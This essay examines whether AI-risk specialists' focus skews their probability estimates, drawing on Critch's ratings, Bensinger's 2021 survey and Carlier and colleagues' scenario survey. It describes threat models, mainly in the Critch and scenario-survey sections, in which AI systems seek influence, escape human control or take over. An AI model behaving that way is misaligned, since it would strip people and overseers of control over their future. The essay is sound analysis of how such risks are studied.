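Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has suggested that people concerned with AI risk may be somewhat too focused on misalignment compared with misuse and concentration of power. A speaker at a 2025 effective altruism summit in Vancouver similarly said that people discussing AI safety paid too little attention to the power a few people could gain if alignment succeeded. Both were discussing how to divide effort and attention, not which risk is more probable.

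Readers challenged Todd's suggestion on different grounds. One commenter disputed the value of the work, predicting that most attempts to prevent power concentration would do net harm by spreading dangerous technology. Another disputed the danger, because they could not see how humans could control a superintelligent system. Anyone who says a field has the wrong focus invites both objections unless they say whether the claim rests on probability, tractability or neglect.

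When a specialist publishes an estimate for only one risk, readers can also mistake it for a ranking. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a reader asked for his estimate of AI risk as a whole. Power-seeking AI would make up most of a 6% total but only a tenth of a 50% total. The reader thought anyone who estimates a specific existential risk should also give a more general figure, partly to help people set priorities. The reader also pointed out that a narrow definition of misaligned AI lowers the estimate for it by moving some of the danger into the broader category of AI risk.

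### Andrew Critch's ratings of research areas

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, scored the neglect of AI research areas separately from their usefulness. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), he gave each of ten areas scores out of 10 for how much contributions to it would help existential safety, how much a researcher would learn from it, and how neglected it was. By existential safety he meant preventing AI from posing risks at least as bad, morally, as human extinction. He called the scores entirely subjective.

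| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
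| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch scored how neglected a research area was separately from how helpful it was. He gave agent foundations, the basic theory of agents and their decisions, the highest score for neglect but only 3 for helpfulness. He gave fairness research, which tries to stop automated decisions from treating people unfairly, 6 for helpfulness, although he thought it was not particularly neglected. Across the ten areas, the correlation between helpfulness and neglect in 2020 is about 0.5, so the scores tend to rise together, but one would be a poor substitute for the other.

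His neglect scores reflect his judgment of whether an area had made adequate technical progress, which depends partly on how much progress he thought the world needed. They don't measure the percentage by which a newcomer would enlarge a field. He gave human-robot interaction a 4 because he wanted almost the whole AI field to move into it eventually, but he suggested a 3 for readers who care about neglect because they want a large influence on a small field. Multiplying his neglect and helpfulness scores would therefore risk counting some considerations twice.

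Critch's helpfulness scores rate what extra research would achieve, not how likely a risk is. He gave 1 out of 10 to preference learning, which trains AI systems to model what people want. He expected companies to use it mainly to sell products and advertising, and he thought that progress on alignment in general would bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time for international treaties. His low score is compatible with a high risk of takeover.

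Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which researchers train several AI systems that interact with one another, only 2 for helpfulness, because he expected companies to use it to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines that might endanger society. Yet in the same discussion he wrote that most of the existential risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries comes from the complex behaviour of multi-agent systems, and from people underestimating it. This example shows even more clearly that his helpfulness scores are a poor guide to how likely he thought a risk was.

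### Critch's probabilities

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) gives several concrete stories of extinction, which the 2020 ratings did not include. In one, companies adopt software that automates management, because firms that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, and regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. People enjoy cheap goods for a while, until the companies use up resources that humans need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. In another, two countries set up systems that retaliate automatically against an attack, and one system malfunctions.

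Critch told several versions of the first story, changing which jobs the companies automate first and how banks respond. The outcome stays the same because competition pushes everyone in the same direction, so correcting one company or one AI system would not prevent it. He wanted researchers concerned with existential risk to study such processes much more.

Critch also told a reader about these stories after the reader had doubted whether social problems of this kind should be the main focus of research. He said the stories illustrated a class of failures that made up most of the probability he gave to human extinction from advanced AI, and he wondered whether they would change the reader's mind. So takeover specialists are not the only people who study the risks they think are likely.

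In this exchange, Critch used the probability of a disaster to argue for what to prioritize, which leaves open how tractable the work is. One reviewer found his story plausible but drew a different conclusion. The reviewer thought the disaster would require failures of both coordination and alignment, so fixing either might prevent it. The reviewer guessed that technical researchers could achieve more by working on alignment, but added that for any particular person, the difference probably mattered less than which topic interested them more.

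In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), Critch put the probability that humanity will not survive the development of AI at 85%. He assigned 35% to extinction after people lose control of one of the first systems with human-level general intelligence, and a further 50% to what he called industrial dehumanization, in which automated industries gradually form an economy that doesn't need people. Dehumanization therefore accounts for 59% of his total.

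Loss of control comes before dehumanization in Critch's estimate. Humanity has a 65% chance of surviving loss of control on these figures, so the 50% for dehumanization implies about a 77% chance of it in the futures where humanity survives. If somebody eliminated the risk of losing control, and the rescued futures faced that same 77%, the total probability of extinction would fall only from 85% to 77%. Eliminating dehumanization instead would cut it to 35%. Loss of control accounts for two-fifths of Critch's probability of extinction, but eliminating it alone would reduce that probability by less than a tenth.

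The shares also depend on the deadline for extinction. Critch expected most of the loss-of-control risk to fall before 2030 and to leave everyone dead before 2040. In most of the dehumanization futures, he expected the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050. His risk of extinction before 2040 would therefore come mainly from loss of control. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the copy on the forum LessWrong, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, gives 44% rather than 40% for the part of the dehumanization risk between 2030 and 2040.

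Critch left his estimate for loss of control at 35%, and separately called it "much more imminent but also much less neglected" than when he first worried about it. He still spent one or one and a half working days a week on it. He spent most of his time on a healthcare company because he wanted to strengthen industries that exist to serve humans, an approach he thought effective altruists were neglecting.

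However, his account of his career makes it hard to rule out that his focus influenced his estimate. He says that around 2015 or 2016 he concluded that dangers involving many AI systems would be even more neglected than those involving one, because they are harder to pin down, and then began looking for ways to address them. He later published claims that such dangers make up most of the risk. He may have believed this all along, or years of work on a neglected danger may have made it seem more probable. An estimate recorded before he changed direction would help show which is right.

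### Two ways a leak could work

Psychologists have described errors that could let a person's work distort an estimate without the person noticing. Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, called one of them attribute substitution. People who face a hard question often answer an easier one without realising it. The probability of an AI takeover is very hard to judge, and it is much easier to say how vividly one can picture a takeover, or how alarming it is that so few people are trying to prevent one.

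Kahneman and Tversky (1973) demonstrated the effect in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They described a graduate student called Tom W. as intelligent and orderly, with little sympathy for other people. One group of participants estimated how many graduate students were in each of nine fields. A second group judged how much Tom resembled a typical student in each field, and a third ranked the fields by the probability that he was studying them. The probability rankings correlated at 0.97 with the judgments of resemblance and at −0.65 with the estimated sizes of the fields. People asked about probability had in effect answered a question about resemblance and paid almost no attention to how common each field was.

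Forecasters of AI catastrophes have no statistics to consult, so an easier question could influence their answers at least as much as it influences people who have statistics and ignore them. Critch told readers of his 2021 stories that if they could envision the stories without too much difficulty, it was probably because they found the market forces behind them fairly realistic. He may be right, but detail also makes a story easier to envision, whether or not the story is likely.

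Tversky and Koehler (1994) dealt with the effect of detail in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some degree of support, written s, which is the apparent strength of the evidence for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

> P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

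If someone splits A into the more specific possibilities A1 and A2, their combined support is usually greater than the support for A alone:

> s(A) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

In one of their experiments, students judged how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. Those asked about natural causes as a whole gave an average of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages of 22%, 18% and 33% add up to 73%. Splitting the same category into parts raised the total by 15 percentage points.

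The same thing could happen to a specialist. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that takeover has a support of 3 and all other AI disasters together also have 3, so takeover gets 50%. If a researcher then spends a year describing three routes to takeover with a combined support of 4.5, its probability rises to 4.5 out of 7.5, or 60%. The researcher might have learned something that year that justified an increase, but the formula gives 60% even if they found no new evidence.

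These two errors could push estimates of a neglected risk in opposite directions. If people judge the risk's probability by how alarmed they are that it is neglected, they will rate it too high. But fewer people write detailed scenarios about a neglected risk, so support theory predicts that most forecasters will rate it too low. The few people who study it could then overestimate it while everyone else underestimates it. Neither experiment tested people who had spent years on a question, so the size of either effect among AI researchers is unknown.

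### Why focus and estimate might match without bias

People often choose to work on dangers they already consider likely. Critch describes doing this twice. In 2011, he thought for some months about a presentation on deep learning, the technique behind most of today's AI, and came to believe that it would take off and create a need for a great deal of alignment work. That worry led him to help build a community of people who think critically about the future. In 2020, he reported a similar worry that alignment research would succeed in its narrow aims before society was ready for the results.

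One forum commenter raised this selection problem by comparing appealing to alignment researchers' pessimism with observing that most theologians believe in God. The commenter thought better evidence would be someone who had been building AI systems and switched to alignment because of what they had learned. That would rule out pessimism held from the beginning, but the person might still have had other reasons for changing jobs.

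Specialists may also know more. Critch bases his fear of dehumanization partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues. He concludes from them that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. Few outsiders could have collected that evidence, although his colleagues may not be typical. Another forum writer gives little weight to surveys of AI experts because most of them don't regard forecasting the effects of very powerful AI as part of their job. If that is right, a specialist's higher estimate could be more accurate.

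If specialists in several different risks each gave their own topic most of the total, superior knowledge could not explain the whole pattern. Shares of the same set of catastrophes must add up to 100%, so two groups cannot both be right to claim 60% for theirs. Christiano's and Critch's estimates do not conflict in this way. Takeover makes up 48% of Christiano's total and loss of control makes up 41% of Critch's, although Christiano's total includes ruined futures in which people survive and Critch's counts only extinction.

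Different researchers' categories also overlap. Christiano's default picture of an alignment failure, as he described it to Filan, was a world that gradually goes wrong while humans understand less and less of what is happening. This is close to Critch's story of automated companies. In April 2021 Christiano published a similar story and called it an alignment failure in the title. The reviewer who thought that Critch's disaster needed two failures said the same of Christiano's, and found the two stories quite similar.

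Suppose two researchers both expect a 10% chance of sudden takeover, a 20% chance of gradual drift and a 10% chance of other disasters. If one counts the drift as misalignment and the other counts it as a failure of coordination, misalignment makes up 75% of the first researcher's total and 25% of the second's. Each could then appear to favour their own speciality, even though they differ only in how they classify the drift. Critch's 2024 category does differ from misalignment in substance, however. He argues that obedient AI systems would not prevent dehumanization, because some of their owners would be content to see humanity replaced.

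### A survey of familiarity and concern

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed AI experts about how familiar they were with safety research and how worried they were. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey.

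Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. One safety concept was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, but the correlation was modest (−0.23), so familiarity statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

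Some differences between groups look larger. Field also asked about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the people familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism about AI safety may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

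The correlation would look the same if the influence ran the other way, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence than people who think the danger is overstated. It would also look the same if reading many alarming arguments made people too worried, or if informed people were right to be worried.

The safety researchers, though few, could account for much of the correlation. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, they averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. That puts safety researchers nearly one and a half standard deviations below everyone else. If their familiarity with instrumental convergence was one and a half standard deviations above everyone else's, that alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18, even if familiarity and concern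 were unrelated within each profession.

Field ran one test that could separate cause from effect, randomly assigning respondents to read one of four short passages. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data were not strong enough to show that the passages caused the rise. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, and the reading took less than five minutes. A test this small and brief could easily miss a small effect, and it is weak evidence about what years of full-time work might do.

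The survey also asked about catastrophic risks in general, without asking respondents to divide them by cause. One respondent thought the main misconception was that catastrophic risk comes from rogue AI, when it could come from slow harms to society such as growing inequality. Someone with this view might be very worried without knowing much of the research on takeover. Even a strong correlation between familiarity and general concern would not show whether takeover specialists overestimate takeover's share of the total risk.

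Researchers could learn more by recording people's estimates for several AI risks before they choose a speciality and again after a few years of work. If the estimates for the chosen risk were high at the start, people had chosen work to fit their beliefs. If the estimates rose only later, the work had probably changed them. Researchers would still have to check whether the specialists had found new evidence or had merely become used to imagining one kind of disaster.

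## The 2021 survey that asked about too little safety research

A question's wording can mix probability with neglect even if nobody's judgment is biased. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers tend to be pessimistic about AI. His *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) reports 44 replies (about 38%).

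For both questions, respondents estimated how likely a particular cause was to make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. In the research question, the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". In the misalignment question, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median answer was 20% for the research question and 30% for the misalignment question, and the means were about 30% and about 40%.

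### What the research question measures

In his notes on the research question, Bensinger told respondents to compare our future with that of a very similar world that makes a huge effort on technical AI safety, not with that of a world to which God had handed a perfect program. His example of such an effort was ten thousand well-coordinated top researchers, running as emulated brains on computers, who work for 200 subjective years before anyone builds human-level AI.

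On the curve that relates risk to effort, the answer is the difference between two heights:

> answer to the research question = R(expected effort) − R(huge effort)

Here R covers every kind of ruined future that the research might prevent, and the formula assumes that the research causes no new disasters. Only the first term is a probability of catastrophe. Subtracting the second term makes the answer depend on tractability, because any risk that research cannot reduce cancels out. The answer also depends on neglect, because it grows with the gap between present effort and the huge effort.

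Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of a catastrophe at 20% and thinks a huge research effort would certainly prevent it. Another puts the probability at 80% and thinks the same effort would prevent a quarter of those catastrophes. Both should answer 20%. If humanity were already making that effort, everyone should answer 0%, including someone who was 90% sure of disaster because they believed the problem had no solution.

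The answer also doesn't measure the marginal value of research. Bensinger's imaginary team would do two million researcher-years of work, so a reduction of 20 percentage points would average 0.00001 points per researcher-year. If research has diminishing returns, we should expect the next real researcher to achieve far more than this average, but we can't work out how much more from the survey.

Answers to questions of this kind also cannot be added together. Suppose there is a 15% chance of a takeover that any one of three remedies would prevent: enough research, a treaty limiting AI, or strict regulation of laboratories. A forecaster asked separately about too little research, the lack of a treaty and weak regulation should answer 15% each time. Those answers add up to 45%, although the chance of a takeover is only 15%. Supporters of each remedy could truthfully attribute the full 15% to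 the neglect of their own remedy. Christiano's figures for takeover, other deaths and other ruined futures can be added because he assigned each outcome to only one category.

The words "as a result of" also caused confusion. Before releasing the results, Bensinger invited readers to guess them in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* (2021). One commenter first took the research question to be about futures in which a lack of research was the key reason for the loss, and answered 2.5%. After reading the note about a huge effort, the commenter raised this to 4% and called the question a bit weird. They expected that ten thousand researchers with 200 years would soon notice that the biggest remaining problems were not technical, and would turn to moral philosophy, political science and governance. They also expected that researchers told to stick to technical work would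 disguise the rest as technical. The commenter put existential risk from AI as a whole at very roughly 7%. The share they attributed to insufficient research therefore rose from about a third to more than half, though their estimate of the total risk had not changed.

### How respondents explained their answers

Bensinger published the individual answers without names. Of the 43 people who gave a single number for each question, 29 gave a higher probability for the misalignment question, 9 gave the same for both, and 5 gave a higher probability for the research question. Several explained the difference.

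| Research question | Misalignment question | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | Avoiding disaster takes much more than technical research |
| 26% | 66% | Developers may apply a solution badly or not at all, competition may punish those who use it, or there may be no solution |
| 20% | 50% | Work on how AI is deployed matters a lot and does not count as technical research |
| 10% | 12% | The people who build AI might not follow the researchers' advice |
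| 73% | 70% | Some AI problems other than misalignment also have technical solutions |
| 10% | 5% | A massive research effort might also fix failures of coordination |

The respondent who answered 20% and 90% considered enough technical research "necessary but not sufficient". A journalist could make this person look moderate by quoting the 20% as their estimate of the risk from AI, or close to despair by quoting the 90%. The 90% is a much better guide to how likely they thought a catastrophe was, because the 20% mostly reflects their doubt that research alone would save humanity.

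The respondent who answered 10% and 5% had almost the opposite view. They thought a truly massive programme of purely technical AI research might prevent disasters such as nuclear war or authoritarian rule. At least half of their 10% must therefore come from dangers other than misalignment. They called the 5% much better grounded and didn't really know what probability to give the rest. Someone quoting the 10% as a "risk from too little AI safety research" would probably give the impression that all of it was misalignment. The two respondents' answers differ by a factor of 2 on the research question and 18 on the misalignment question.

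Respondents also imagined different kinds of research effort. A technical researcher at OpenAI answered 15% and 30%, assuming the ten thousand researchers would hand a blueprint to whoever eventually built the AI. This person's answer to the research question would rise to about 30% if the researchers built the AI themselves. Another respondent reasoned that a civilisation willing to delay AI for such a project would be patient enough to avoid most of the danger, and gave similar answers to the two questions, 25% and 30%. A MIRI researcher who answered 50% and 70% was imagining alignment research going much better than it does now, rather than an ideal effort.

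The misalignment question is closer to a plain probability, because it names what goes wrong instead of what would have fixed it. Respondents could still read it in different ways. A strategy researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute answered 50%, which included futures in which nobody ever builds AI advanced enough to do what people want. The researcher thought the figure might be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another respondent answered 56% and said that a literal reading would lower it to 38%, since the people deploying AI may themselves want something bad.

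One respondent gave ranges instead of single numbers, 10–50% for the research question and 10–90% for the misalignment question, and said their probabilities were too unstable to narrow down. But they were much more comfortable calling AI risk one of the problems with the highest expected value, which a group should treat as its top priority on the assumption that nobody else would step in to solve it.

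### The case for asking both questions

Bensinger had planned to ask only the research question. Carl Shulman, who commented on his drafts, proposed adding something like the misalignment question. The survey included both, according to its notes to respondents, in case the answers were very different, for instance because someone saw a significant risk of misalignment even after a major research effort. The survey was therefore designed to reveal the gap, and a reader who has both figures and the notes has little reason to confuse the two. Bensinger also advised against drawing strong conclusions, partly because the averages leave out the many caveats that respondents added.

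He asked about research because in 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% probability to a similar scenario. In that scenario, researchers fail to solve at least one technical safety problem, and the future permanently loses much of its value as a result. He considered this reasonably close to the research question. Only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) answered above 10%, and he acknowledged that this cast some doubt on his prediction.

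If a safety problem has no solution, the research community would fail to solve it, which would make the 2017 claim true. But the loss would not count towards the research question, because a huge effort would fail as well. The respondent who answered 26% and 66% gave this possibility as one reason for the difference. Some researchers who answered 10% or less might therefore have agreed with the claim as Bensinger first worded it.

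Later writers have reported the results with varying care. *Polls and surveys*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, gives both medians and the cause each refers to. The same group's *List of p(doom) values*, which collects estimates of the probability of very bad outcomes from AI, includes a mean from "44 AI safety researchers in 2021" without naming the question, so readers cannot tell whether the number measures the danger of misalignment or the harm that more research could avert.

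In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander listed people's estimates of AI risk, giving about 30% for the average person working in AI alignment. He introduced the list by discussing the risk of human extinction. In the 2021 survey, the mean answer to the research question and the median answer to the misalignment question were both about 30%. If his figure came from the survey, it was an estimate of the chance of a drastic loss of value, which could occur without anyone dying.

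### A broader risk with a lower estimate

Another survey published in 2021 asked about a wider range of catastrophes and got lower estimates. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021) sent it to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 and received 75 replies. Most of their questions concerned how an AI catastrophe might happen, but they also asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median was 10% and the mean 23%, compared with 30% and about 40% for Bensinger's misalignment question.

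Carlier and colleagues' definition covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, including through misuse as well as misalignment. One reader pointed out that it even seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that would not have happened if someone had built an aligned AI by then. The survey team confirmed that they had meant to include such cases, but conceded that respondents may not have read the question that way. This definition partly describes a risk by its missing remedy, since it would count such a war as an AI catastrophe because people lacked the AI to prevent it.

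A consistent person must give the broader event at least as high a probability as the narrower one, but this need not hold between two different groups, and Bensinger's sample contained more pessimists. His colleagues at MIRI made up 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer, compared with 1 of 43 in the other survey. The MIRI respondents' mean answers were 70% on the research question and 80% on the misalignment question, compared with about 19% and 28% for those who named a different employer.

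Leaving out MIRI respondents and people who named no employer brings the mean for the misalignment question most of the way down to the other survey's 23%. The median falls only from 30% to 26%, still far above the other survey's 10%. A few very high answers therefore explain much of the difference in means but little of the difference in medians.

The form of the questions probably contributed. Bensinger let people write any number, while Carlier and colleagues offered a list that began at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. Bensinger thought this list would make low answers look normal. Some of Carlier and colleagues' respondents may also have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, despite the survey's definition. Bensinger asked about a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, which sounds more likely than extinction.

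Even "drastically" had no agreed threshold. Bensinger said in the discussion that losing a tenth of the future's potential would qualify, while a commenter cited the philosopher Toby Ord's view that very little remains after an existential catastrophe. Bensinger had left the word vague because he thought the threshold would seldom matter, since most AI disasters would destroy nearly everything of value. But one respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, said their answers were a compromise between a great future that could have been much better and a destroyed world.

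Bensinger suggested that his reputation for pessimism might have affected who replied or what they answered. He found that his colleagues, who made up about 15% of the people he contacted and 19% of those who named an employer, were not much more willing to reply than others. This does not show whether pessimists elsewhere were keener to answer than optimists. Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes, so the two surveys cannot show which median is nearer the truth. They also cannot show that catastrophe from misalignment is more likely than AI catastrophe in general, which includes it.

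Carlier and colleagues also measured the effect of effort more clearly, by asking for the probability of catastrophe if AI safety and governance received no further money or work from people aligned with effective altruism, longtermism or rationality, and nothing else important changed. Longtermism is the view that people should give great weight to the distant future, and rationality here means a movement devoted to clearer reasoning. Under that condition, the median rose from 10% to 25% and the mean from 23% to 32%. Because each figure is a probability at a stated level of effort, subtracting one from the other shows roughly how much the respondents expected these communities to reduce the risk. In Bensinger's research question, respondents had to do the subtraction in their heads and report only the result.

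*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Scott Alexander's short summary of the survey, blurs the condition by describing the 25% as the risk "if we don't make a directed effort to prevent it". The survey question asked respondents to assume away only the work of particular communities, so governments, companies and everyone else could still act. The risk with no prevention at all would presumably be higher.

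### Technical and strategy researchers

Bensinger asked respondents to tick one box if they had done a lot of technical AI safety research and another if they had done a lot on governance or strategy. Twenty-six people ticked only the technical box, ten ticked only the strategy box, two ticked both, and six ticked neither. The following averages for the two largest groups come from the published answers.

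| | Technical only (26 people) | Strategy only (10 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Research question, median | 22.5% | 12% |
| Research question, mean | 34% | 19% |
| Misalignment question, median | 35% | 16.5% |
| Misalignment question, mean | 42% | 32% |

Technical researchers gave higher answers on every measure, which may be because their work made misalignment seem more likely or technical research seem more necessary. But four of the 26 worked at MIRI, and none of the strategy researchers named MIRI as their employer. Excluding those four lowers the technical medians to 20% and 30% and removes a good part of the difference on both questions. So the comparison partly reflects where people worked rather than what kind of research they did.

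The strategy group is also so small that one person can change its averages a lot. One strategy researcher answered 80% on the research question and 95% on the misalignment question. Without that person, the group's mean falls from 19% to 12% on the first question and from 32% to 25% on the second. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the 15-point difference in means on the research question would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to +34 points, which includes zero.

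Comparing each person's two answers is a better test of whether specialists overrate their own remedy. If so, technical researchers should think research could avert more of the danger from misalignment than strategy researchers think it could. The means appear to support this. The technical group's mean for the research question is 80% of its mean for the misalignment question, compared with 59% for the strategy group. But the typical respondent in each group gave similar answers to both questions, with a median gap of 5 points among technical researchers and 3 among strategy researchers. The contrast in means comes mostly from three strategy researchers who answered 50% to the misalignment question and between 10% and 20% to the research question. One of them was the person who would have said 15% instead of 50% on a narrower reading.

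Many of the answers were also quick guesses. One technical researcher spent about three minutes on the questions, and another said a change of mood could easily move their answers by tens of percentage points. Differences of 10 or 15 points between small groups are hard to interpret when individual answers are that unstable.

Almost everyone in the survey had already chosen to work on AI risk, so even a large and reliable difference between the groups would be weak evidence of how AI safety researchers compare with other people. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (2023) objected to citing surveys of long-term AI researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind without a caveat about this kind of selection. The commenter who had answered 4% to the research question acknowledged a possible motive for bias, since higher estimates of AI risk would make their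 own past and future work seem more important, but their estimate was only a fifth of the survey's median.

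## The 2021 survey that divided risk among scenarios

Bensinger did not ask his respondents to divide the danger among several causes. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett did so in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Their 75 respondents, whose median estimate for an AI catastrophe of any kind was 10%, assumed that such a catastrophe had happened and gave the probability of each of five scenarios:

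- **Superintelligence.** A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The scenario takes its name from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.
- **Influence-seeking systems.** Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. Once the systems are capable enough, humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future. Christiano described this in part 2 of his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*.
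- **Easy-to-measure goals.** AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence. This comes from part 1 of the same essay.
- **War.** Humans fight a war that would not have caused an existential catastrophe without developments in AI.
- **Misuse.** Someone intentionally uses AI to cause the catastrophe, other than in such a war.

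A sixth option, "other scenarios", covered everything else. The first three scenarios are all forms of misaligned takeover.

The median probabilities for the five named scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means were between 15% and 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". The median total for the three takeover scenarios was 50%, although their separate medians add up to 37.5% at most. The gap arises because different respondents favoured different scenarios, and the median for one scenario barely reflects the few people who consider it very likely.

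Respondents disagreed a lot, despite these similar averages. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. A quarter of respondents gave the superintelligence scenario 5% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Respondents also had little confidence in their own answers. Their median confidence rating was 2, on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

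### What a conditional share leaves out

The survey's answers are conditional shares, because they assume that an AI catastrophe has happened. To turn such a share into an ordinary probability, we have to multiply:

> probability of takeover = probability of an AI catastrophe × takeover's conditional share

Two forecasters with invented estimates show how much the first factor matters.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
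|---|---|---|
| Probability of an AI catastrophe | 4% | 80% |
| Takeover's conditional share | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of takeover | 2% | 40% |

The forecasters would answer the question about scenarios identically, although one thinks a takeover is 20 times as likely as the other does. Real respondents differed even more, with estimates for an AI catastrophe of any kind ranging from 0.1% to 100%, according to Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. If takeover made up 50% of the risk, its probability would be 0.05% at one end of that range and 50% at the other.

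The overall probability matters to someone choosing between AI and another danger, such as pandemics. It matters much less to someone who has already decided to work on AI, because it multiplies the probability of every AI scenario equally and doesn't change how they compare. That person still needs to know how bad each outcome would be. The definition of an existential catastrophe sets a minimum severity, but a future in which humans have lost *some* influence to machines could be much better than one in which a war has killed everyone.

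The person also needs to know what one more worker could change, especially because the survey's averages are so even. If the mean shares of the named scenarios differ by a factor of only 1.2, a twentyfold difference in the number of people working on them could easily matter more than the difference in shares.

Progress on preventing a popular danger can also raise a neglected danger's conditional share without changing its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that takeover would have a 30% probability if nobody tried to prevent it, and that all other AI catastrophes, which are neglected, together have a 10% probability. The others make up a quarter of the total. If researchers then reduce the risk of takeover to 10%, the others make up half, although their own probability is still 10%. Readers who were told only about the rise from 25% to 50% might think the neglected dangers were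 becoming more likely.

### Using the shares to set priorities

In 2023 a reader, Maxime Riche, tried to infer priorities from the results. Riche matched each scenario with a field of work that might prevent it, and calculated that work on cooperation would be only half as important as work on the hard version of AI alignment. Clarke doubted that the survey could support this, because the respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and fields did not match scenarios one to one. Better cooperation, for example, might prevent both misalignment and war. He expected comparisons of specific plans to be much more useful.

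Riche replied that uncertainty might be a reason to support several kinds of work, but was not a strong reason to discard the survey unless better information existed elsewhere. Riche also thought that the takeover scenarios overlapped little with war and misuse, and that broad comparisons were worth making because they took so much less work than detailed ones. Riche claimed only that the fields might be of similar importance, and left neglectedness and tractability to be judged separately. This limited inference is reasonable if the outcomes are about equally bad and each field can prevent only its own scenario. Clarke's example of cooperation is a good reason to doubt the second condition.

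Another reader objected that experts' views about the chance of a good outcome do not show whether to stop AI research or fund more of it. The survey team agreed. They wanted to know only what respondents thought the cause would be if something went wrong, and had chosen to study threats and leave interventions to others.

Carlier and colleagues did hope to influence which scenarios were studied further. They pointed out that the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although respondents gave all of them similar probabilities. Most of the scenarios that respondents described under "other" had never appeared in a public write-up. The team concluded that more study of the neglected scenarios would be valuable. This reasoning is sound because it uses neglect to judge the value of more research and takes the probabilities as given. On tractability, they acknowledged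 that the persistent disagreement might mean progress was difficult, but thought easy gains probably remained because so little work had been done.

### Prominent scenarios and the pull towards an even split

The team selected the five scenarios because they had been the most prominent in earlier discussions. Respondents had to think of any other dangers themselves. Power concentration was not one of the five, though a coup by a company or government using AI could count as misuse. Alexander's summary of the misuse scenario includes a dictatorship that entrenches itself forever and a permanent oligarchy of billionaires. But nobody can tell from the results how much of the misuse figure comes from such cases.

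Three of the six options were takeovers. A respondent who knew nothing and split the probability evenly would give each option about 17%, for a takeover total of 50%. The actual results were very close to this. The mean for each named scenario was between 15% and 18%, and the median takeover total was exactly 50%.

Psychologists call the pull towards an even split partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. On this account, changing the number of options is enough to change the estimates, whereas support theory attributes higher estimates to the evidence that a detailed description brings to mind.

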